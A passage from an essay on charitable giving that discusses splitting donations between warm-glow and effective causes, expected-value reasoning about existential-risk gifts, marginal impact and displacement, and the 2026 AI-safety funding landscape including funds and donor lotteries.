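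Matching funds moved more money in another experiment, in which researchers analyzed answers from 359 of the 421 people recruited. Some were offered a match of 5% for giving everything to their favorite charity, 25% for an even split and 50% for giving everything to the effective charity. These offers raised average donations to the effective charity by 55%, from $17.77 to $27.47, and cost $3.73 per participant in matching funds. A donor who cares mainly about impact might therefore do more by funding such matches than by giving directly, as long as the extra donations would otherwise have gone to other people's favorite charities.

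Caviola and Greene also ran a version in which the effective charity worked on global poverty, animal welfare or global catastrophic risk. The increase from offering a split did not differ significantly between the three causes. This is encouraging but weak evidence that splitting works for existential risk too, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. The researchers had also presented the charity as highly effective, whereas a donor who has to judge an AI-safety group for herself doesn't have that assurance.

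The researchers then built a public website, Giving Multiplier, based on the same ideas. In its first 14 months it raised more than $1.5 million, and the median donor gave 60% to the effective charity. The site had no control group, but 73% of donors said they hadn't previously heard of the effective charity they chose. So splitting can work outside the laboratory, at least as an introduction to effective giving. None of these experiments tested Yudkowsky's claim that a small gift made for the warm glow keeps a donor altruistic for longer.

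### Can a donor buy the feeling on purpose?

A donor who knows that she is paying for a feeling may stop getting it. Wei Dai, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, compared fuzzies to the pleasure of buying a lottery ticket, which largely disappears once the buyer understands the odds. On that comparison, the pleasure of holding a door open should fade once a person knows that it isn't the best use of her time. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the appeal of a lottery ticket rests on a confusion, so understanding removes it, while the pleasure of helping someone is built in. The case of the donor who felt the same about $500 and $50,000 supports Nesov, since knowing about the difference did little to change the feeling. But whether the feeling survives probably varies from person to person, as Yudkowsky warned. A donor who stops getting it has lost at most 5% of her budget and can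 stop spending money on it.

It would be worse if the small gift replaced the large one. One commenter cited people who change their profile pictures to raise awareness of child abuse and then feel they have done their part. Someone else argued that small kindnesses make people more helpful for some time afterwards. Neither offered data, and Caviola and Greene asked for both gifts in a single decision, so their results don't show what happens when a warm gift comes first. A cautious donor can send the $2,000 before spending the $100, which fits Yudkowsky's description of the lawyer's check as buying the right to volunteer at the soup kitchen.

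Other critics want to combine good feeling and impact rather than separate them. Charities could tell more vivid stories about their most effective work, and donors could learn to enjoy being effective, as some already do. One person who commented on the 2%/8% proposal would feel guilty about giving a significant amount to an obviously less cost-effective charity. Such a donor doesn't need a separate gift for the warm glow. For most people, though, existential risk is hard to make vivid, because its main beneficiaries don't exist yet and can't tell their stories. Relying on pride in results is also risky because, as Niehaus's model showed, it gives donors a motive to believe flattering things about their impact. A donor who gets the good feeling elsewhere has less reason to defend her main choice, and I think that matters at least as much as the gain in efficiency.

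A milder way to join them is to keep the warm gift but choose it with some care. *Remix of: Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2020) recommends asking how narrow the cause behind the feeling really is, because a slightly broader version may offer much better opportunities. Using the numbers above, suppose the donor wants 100 fuzzies from her $100 and as many utilons as possible. If she buys the fuzzies from the warm charity, she spends about $9 on them and ends up with 918 utilons. If she buys them from the strong compromise, she spends about $15 and ends up with 939. The gain is only about 2%, so a small warm gift doesn't deserve much research.

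### Where the money comes from, and what other people think

The arithmetic so far treats every dollar spent on good feeling as a dollar lost to impact. *Impact = intervention chosen*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues that when most people decide not to give to the local food pantry, they spend the money on eating out, not on malaria nets or AI safety. People keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of spending. Yudkowsky has himself warned that arguing over which cause is best may reduce the total amount of altruism.

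This is a good reason not to talk other people out of their local giving, but it is a weaker objection to separate purchases. If the $100 for the food pantry comes out of a donor's restaurant budget, it takes nothing from her impact budget, and she can afford more than 5%. But she needs to know which budget the money really comes from. In Caviola and Greene's main experiment, everyone divided a single sum, so what one charity gained came mostly from the other's share.

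A gift to existential-risk work may lower the donor's status. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a very generous donor takes money and time from a few people close to her to help billions by a tiny amount each. The billions don't notice, but her friends, partner and relatives do, and they may punish her for it. Roko thought the effect was worse for causes that seem weird, and reported pressure from family and friends. Roko also mentioned someone important in the field whose partner wanted them to do less.

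These are anecdotes, and one person replied that partners resent anything that takes a lot of time and money, altruistic or not. Others advised choosing friends who share the cause, or doing the work in a respectable academic setting. AI risk is also far more familiar now than in 2010, which has probably made it less embarrassing to support.

One experiment offers some support for a milder version of Roko's claim. Caviola and Greene asked 394 people to judge three imaginary donors, each of whom felt drawn to a local orphanage but knew that deworming was more effective. Participants saw the donor who split the money evenly as warmer than the one who gave everything to deworming, and as more competent than the one who gave everything to the orphanage. But an even split keeps half the money from the more effective charity, and the experiment didn't test whether giving the orphanage a twentieth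 would be enough to seem warm.

One commenter on the 2%/8% proposal guessed that warm gifts are generally ineffective for gaining influence or status. Another suggested keeping the proportions but giving the 2% to effective charities that are easy to explain to one's mother, such as those recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and the 8% to less popular causes such as AI safety. This would suit a donor who wants to be able to talk about her giving with others but doesn't need to meet the people she helps.

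## Choosing an existential-risk or AI-safety recipient by impact

A donor who follows the 20-to-1 rule makes a small share of her donations for the good feeling and the rest for impact. She still has to decide where the impact money goes, and the rule doesn't help her choose between a group that audits AI models and one that lobbies for regulation.

### Putting outcomes in one unit

A donor can compare very different gifts by stating their results in one unit, such as lives saved, and estimating the probability of each result. In a conversation recorded in Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Yudkowsky used the value of the whole future as his unit. By this measure, an event with a 90% chance of destroying the future is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate such chances well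 enough to distinguish threats of extinction from other global catastrophes.

In a case that effective altruists debated online in 2016, Alex expects to give away $1 million over a lifetime. A poverty charity can save a life for $4,000, so the money would save 250 people. Alex judges that giving it to existential-risk work would do ten times as much good in expectation, equivalent to saving 2,500 lives, but the gift would probably achieve nothing. Alex is averse to risk, so he or she chooses the poverty charity.

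With eight billion people alive, saving 2,500 expected lives means cutting the chance of extinction by about one in 3.2 million, ignoring future generations. If the real effect is below one in 32 million, the poverty charity does more good. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, so Alex might reasonably distrust the estimate. This is a disagreement about the odds rather than an aversion to risk, so Alex can respond by writing down a lower probability and checking whether the ranking changes.

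If Alex does trust the estimate, the usual reason for avoiding risk barely applies. A subsistence farmer is right to refuse a new maize that doubles the average harvest but has a 10% chance of failing completely, because a failed harvest can mean starvation and the extra grain in a good year matters much less. But the 2,500th person saved matters as much as the first, even if saving them adds less to Alex's warm glow.

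Caution on behalf of the world also favors funding work on extinction risk. That work resembles insurance for everyone, and people insure their houses even though they lose money on average. Alex's caution, however, is about whether Alex personally makes a difference.

The best case for Alex is that expected value is easiest to defend when a gamble is repeated often enough for luck to even out, and humanity can go extinct only once. Having more donors barely helps. If their effects add up, a thousand donors like Alex would together cut the risk by one in 3,200, so their $1 billion would still most likely achieve nothing, when it could have saved 250,000 people. Under standard decision theory, they should accept the gamble anyway, though a few philosophers, such as Lara Buchak, think a rational person may care about more than the average outcome. A donor who follows expected value without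 limit is also easy to exploit, since anyone can describe a payoff large enough to outweigh a tiny chance of success.

Following expected value seems right here if the tenfold advantage is based on an explanation of what the money would buy and how that would lower the risk, but wrong if it comes only from multiplying an enormous stake by a made-up probability.

### Where the next dollar does most

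Marginal impact is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar. A research group may have done excellent work with its first $10 million and have little use for another $2,000. Its record is evidence of competence, but the donor also needs to know what additional work more money would allow.

Landsburg (1997) argued in *Giving your all* that a small donor who cares only about the recipients should give everything to one charity. Suppose the next dollar does 10 units of good at charity A and 9 at charity B, and that each extra $1 million a charity receives lowers its figure by one. A gift of $2,000 to A lowers A's figure from 10 to 9.998, which is still above B's 9, so all $2,000 should go to A.

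Landsburg tested the intuition with two charities, the aid agency CARE and the American Cancer Society. If you had decided to give to CARE, hearing that a stranger had just given it $100 wouldn't make you switch to the American Cancer Society. Your own first $100 has the same effect on CARE as the stranger's, so it shouldn't make you switch either.

*The one charity theorem* restates the argument in calculus. Let X be the list of a donor's gifts and u(X) the value of the result. For small gifts, u(X) ≈ u(0) + ∇u · X, where ∇u lists the good that one more dollar would do at each charity. This sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the largest entry in ∇u.

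Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to split a donation. If A has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good per dollar and otherwise does none, its expected value is 6 per dollar. If B reliably does 5, an even split has an expected value of 5.5, which is worse than giving everything to A. Splitting makes more sense if the donor will learn something from a small grant that improves next year's larger one, or if she is averse to risk in the way Alex is.

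A large budget is a better reason to split. With $3 million and the figures above, a donor should give A the first $1 million, which brings it level with B at 9, and then divide the other $2 million equally. In AI safety, even a moderately rich donor's budget can be large enough to split, because some projects need only $30,000 and have little use for another $30,000.

Critics of Landsburg have objected that people can care about several causes at once, and *Scattershot and Worthy Causes* (2006) points out that giving to one charity doesn't mean caring less about the recipients of another. The theorem is consistent with this, because a donor can care equally about two groups of people and still find that her next dollar helps one of them more. Salmon made a stronger objection in *On giving to charity*, which is that people don't have a fixed sum for charity, so a second appeal may draw on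 money they would otherwise have spent on something else. Landsburg's argument therefore applies to an impact budget that the donor has already fixed, and is poor advice to give a friend who has just been moved by an appeal.

### Who would pay otherwise

A donor who ranks projects correctly can still choose the wrong one if somebody else would have covered the cost. Suppose she gives $10,000 to a research group, and a large funder responds by withdrawing $8,000 and spending it on work that does half as much good per dollar. The group gains only $2,000, and the other $8,000 does as much good elsewhere as $4,000 would have done at the group, so her gift does as much good as an extra $6,000 for the group. If she had instead given the $10,000 to a project that nobody else would fund and that does 70% as much good per dollar as the group, her gift would have done as much good as an extra $7,000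 for the group.

If the funder withdraws an amount equal to a share d of the gift and moves it to work that is q times as good, each dollar given is worth 1 − d(1 − q). Displacement doesn't reduce the gift's value if the funder's next choice is just as good (q = 1). In the example, the donor should prefer the stronger group if the funder would withdraw less than $6,000.

A large funder can also change how much the donor wants to give. In the worked example on crowd-out, the impure altruist with an income of 100 cuts her gift from 50 to about 27 when others give 100. A pure altruist who puts equal weight on her own consumption and the charity's total would cut hers from 50 to nothing, since she and the charity would then have 100 each.

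The remaining 27 still pays for real work, since it raises the charity's funds from 100 to 127. But without the warm glow, the impure altruist would have given nothing either, because her first dollar to the charity would be worth 0.4/100 = 0.004 to her as an altruist, while a dollar spent on herself would be worth 0.005. She could send the 27 to a group that the funder has overlooked and feel just as good. If the funder would withdraw 80 cents for each dollar she gives, continuing to give to the same charity would leave it with only about 105.

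### The funders in 2026

Whether displacement is likely depends on who the other funders are. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

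The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* put the 2025 total at $34.33 million, and the fund estimated $20 million to $40 million for 2026. The fund's evaluators work much as Landsburg's argument suggests a large donor should, by specifying how the value of another dollar to each applicant changes as that applicant's funding grows.

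The table adds other large funders from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which relies partly on its compiler's own estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million estimated |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million estimated |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | About $100 million planned |
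| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million expected |

The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the obvious choice for small donors, is closing. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed that August.

Much more money may come from staff at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude and went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that one estimate put employees' pledges at about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the pledges aren't legally binding.

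Little of this money has been donated yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). At least one founder was expected to give to a children's savings program within weeks. The gifts that Canelakes describes as already under way came from the company, and include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Nobody knows how much of the staff money will go to AI safety, and some of it will surely go to global health and animal welfare.

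Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that before the share sale, Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, reasoned that a dollar is worth more to a charity now if the charity will have far more money next year. Coefficient Giving likewise argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. This is a good argument for giving early to groups that are short of money, but it is weaker for groups that Coefficient Giving has already expanded, such as Redwood Research, an AI-safety laboratory for which Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years.

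### Gaps that large funders leave

Small donations can sometimes lead large funders to give more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that many of the organization's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A dollar from someone else can then let Good Ventures give about a dollar more, which makes displacement negative (d = −1). If that Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have done half as much good, the outside dollar is worth $1.50.

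In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered some grants as matching pledges, at rates such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for each outside dollar. Of the $1.61 million it recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, $1.39 million depended on gifts from other donors. The value of such a match depends on where unclaimed money would go. If it would fund equally good work elsewhere, the match adds nothing to the impact of a donor's gift.

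Some funding gaps exist because of who the current funders are. Coefficient Giving noted that Good Ventures may be a poor fit for some conservative policy groups, and that a group working on European policy benefits from having European funders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Donors with no ties to the industry can therefore fund work that an Anthropic executive can't.

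Coefficient Giving also claimed in 2025 that it could usually point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI-safety grants. That estimate deserves some caution because it came from an organization seeking donors to advise, applied to people giving at least $250,000 a year, and predates the large increase in funding in 2026.

Rejection by a large funder is currently only weak evidence that a project is bad, because Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down even good proposals and says that staff time is the main limit on its growth. A donor can ask a group what it would do with her money, which funders have turned it down and why, and whether any of them would give less if she gave more.

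### Letting someone else choose

Asking those questions properly takes time that a $2,000 gift hardly justifies. Donors can instead give to a fund, which pools their money and has a specialist pick the grants. The Transformative AI Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor at the Centre for Effective Altruism, plans to make mostly grants below $150,000 to new projects. Its announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, argues that individuals tend to find already visible organizations, which are often the ones that least need more money. A fund receives thousands of applications and can coordinate with other funders.

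The new fund has only about $1 million in seed money and no track record yet. Most of its grants are expected to achieve little, with a few great successes making up for the rest, so donors will have to wait to judge it. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can promises an outside evaluation in early 2027.

*Closing the LTFF* explains that up to three-quarters of the old fund's balance will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint process with a first round of $15 million to $25 million. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one funder has $9 million, another has $1 million, and both want to support a $1 million project, they pay $900,000 and $100,000. If the larger funder would otherwise have paid the full amount, the smaller one has in effect freed $100,000 for the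 larger one's next choice. This displacement still happens under the rule, but everyone can see it and calculate its size.

A donor lottery leaves the decision to one donor and spares the others the work of choosing a recipient. For example, a hundred people each put in $2,000, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole $200,000 goes. Each person has a 1% chance of directing $200,000, so on average each directs $2,000, the same amount they put in.

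A donor lottery makes research more worthwhile because the winner directs a larger sum. If 40 hours of research would make a gift 20% more effective, it is worth $400 on a gift of $2,000, or $10 an hour, but $40,000 on a gift of $200,000, or $1,000 an hour. The winner does the research, and the other 99 entrants do none. An entrant doesn't need to share the others' values, because what they would fund doesn't affect her chance of winning. The drawback is that 99 of the 100 entrants won't direct any money, which offers little warm glow. A donor who can't accept that for her impact budget probably hasn't fully separated giving for impact from giving for warm glow.

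### Signs that feeling is choosing again

Even donors who set aside separate money for warm-glow giving may let good feeling influence which recipient they choose for the rest. In *Be a charity angel*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Hanson (2011) described overhearing people debate where to give. Most of them favored charities that pay intellectuals to develop and communicate ideas, and most of those who did also spent a lot of time reading about ideas. The observation is uncomfortable for AI-safety donors because much of the money in that field pays clever people to write things the donors enjoy reading. Enjoying a group's essays isn't evidence that the group lowers any risk, though Hanson's observation doesn't prove that the research is useless.

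Hanson's remedy was to reward people who have already achieved something, since it is easier to judge what has worked than what will work. Awarding such prizes regularly would also give others a reason to achieve something. In *Incentives vs. Grants* (2011), a reply to Hanson's post, a blogger agreed but warned that a prize achieves little if it is too small or badly designed. Prizes suit only some AI-safety work. A donor can reward a useful test of dangerous capabilities after other researchers have adopted it, but can't identify a catastrophe that didn't happen and reward whoever prevented it.

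Favoring people one knows is another warning sign, but it is hard to interpret in a small field, where a donor may know a group's founders because she understands the work. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has said that many of its employees have social ties to the AI-safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that review companies like theirs. Transformer raised the concern that such giving would entrench a single worldview. A donor can check for this bias by asking whether she would fund the same proposal from a stranger, or by having someone else rank the proposals with the names removed.

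Donors who want visible credit tend to prefer launches, named programs and events. GiveWell, discussing Hanson's view that much of charity is showing off, observed that even analytical hedge-fund managers seemed to base their giving more on social events than on information. If a donor would lose interest in a grant for accounting staff or computer time that nobody would hear about, the choice is probably based partly on a desire for credit.

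Avoiding evaluations is the most worrying sign, because it keeps the others from being corrected. In Niehaus's model, donors avoid feedback that could spoil a flattering belief, and some evidence suggests that people do this. *Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact* lists several studies in which people seemed reluctant to pay for information about charities' costs and results, though other motives could explain this. Hanson's post *Info Cuts Charity* quotes a finding that telling people about a charity's overhead costs made them less likely to give, even when the charity was extremely efficient. A donor can guard against avoiding evaluations by writing down, before she gives, what result would make her stop, and checking for it a year later.

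Hanson also made a case for doing good where nobody would notice. Hanson (2012), *Marginal charity*, starts from the fact that people usually choose whatever is best for themselves. A small change from that choice leaves them almost no worse off, as 80,000 Hours' *Tiny steps towards an incrementally better world* explains, but it may still help others. Suppose moving a distance z from the best private choice reduces your own benefit by z² and increases other people's by 10z. A step of 1 loses you 1 and gives others 10, while a step of 0.1 loses you only 0.01 and gives others 1, a hundred times as much.

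The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Marginal charity* gives the example of a developer who builds 13 stories when 12 would make the most profit. To a passer-by, 13 stories look no more generous than 12, so the developer gets no credit. For people concerned with the long-term future, the entry gives the equally dull example of paying demographers to extend their projections a little further ahead.

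The high ratio applies only to small steps, so each one does only a small amount of good in total. A donor can't spend $2,000 on this method as she could on a research group. She can use the method in choices outside her impact budget. Within that budget, she can apply the same reasoning by slightly favoring competent groups that are unfashionable or boring, since other donors who want credit will have left them short of money.
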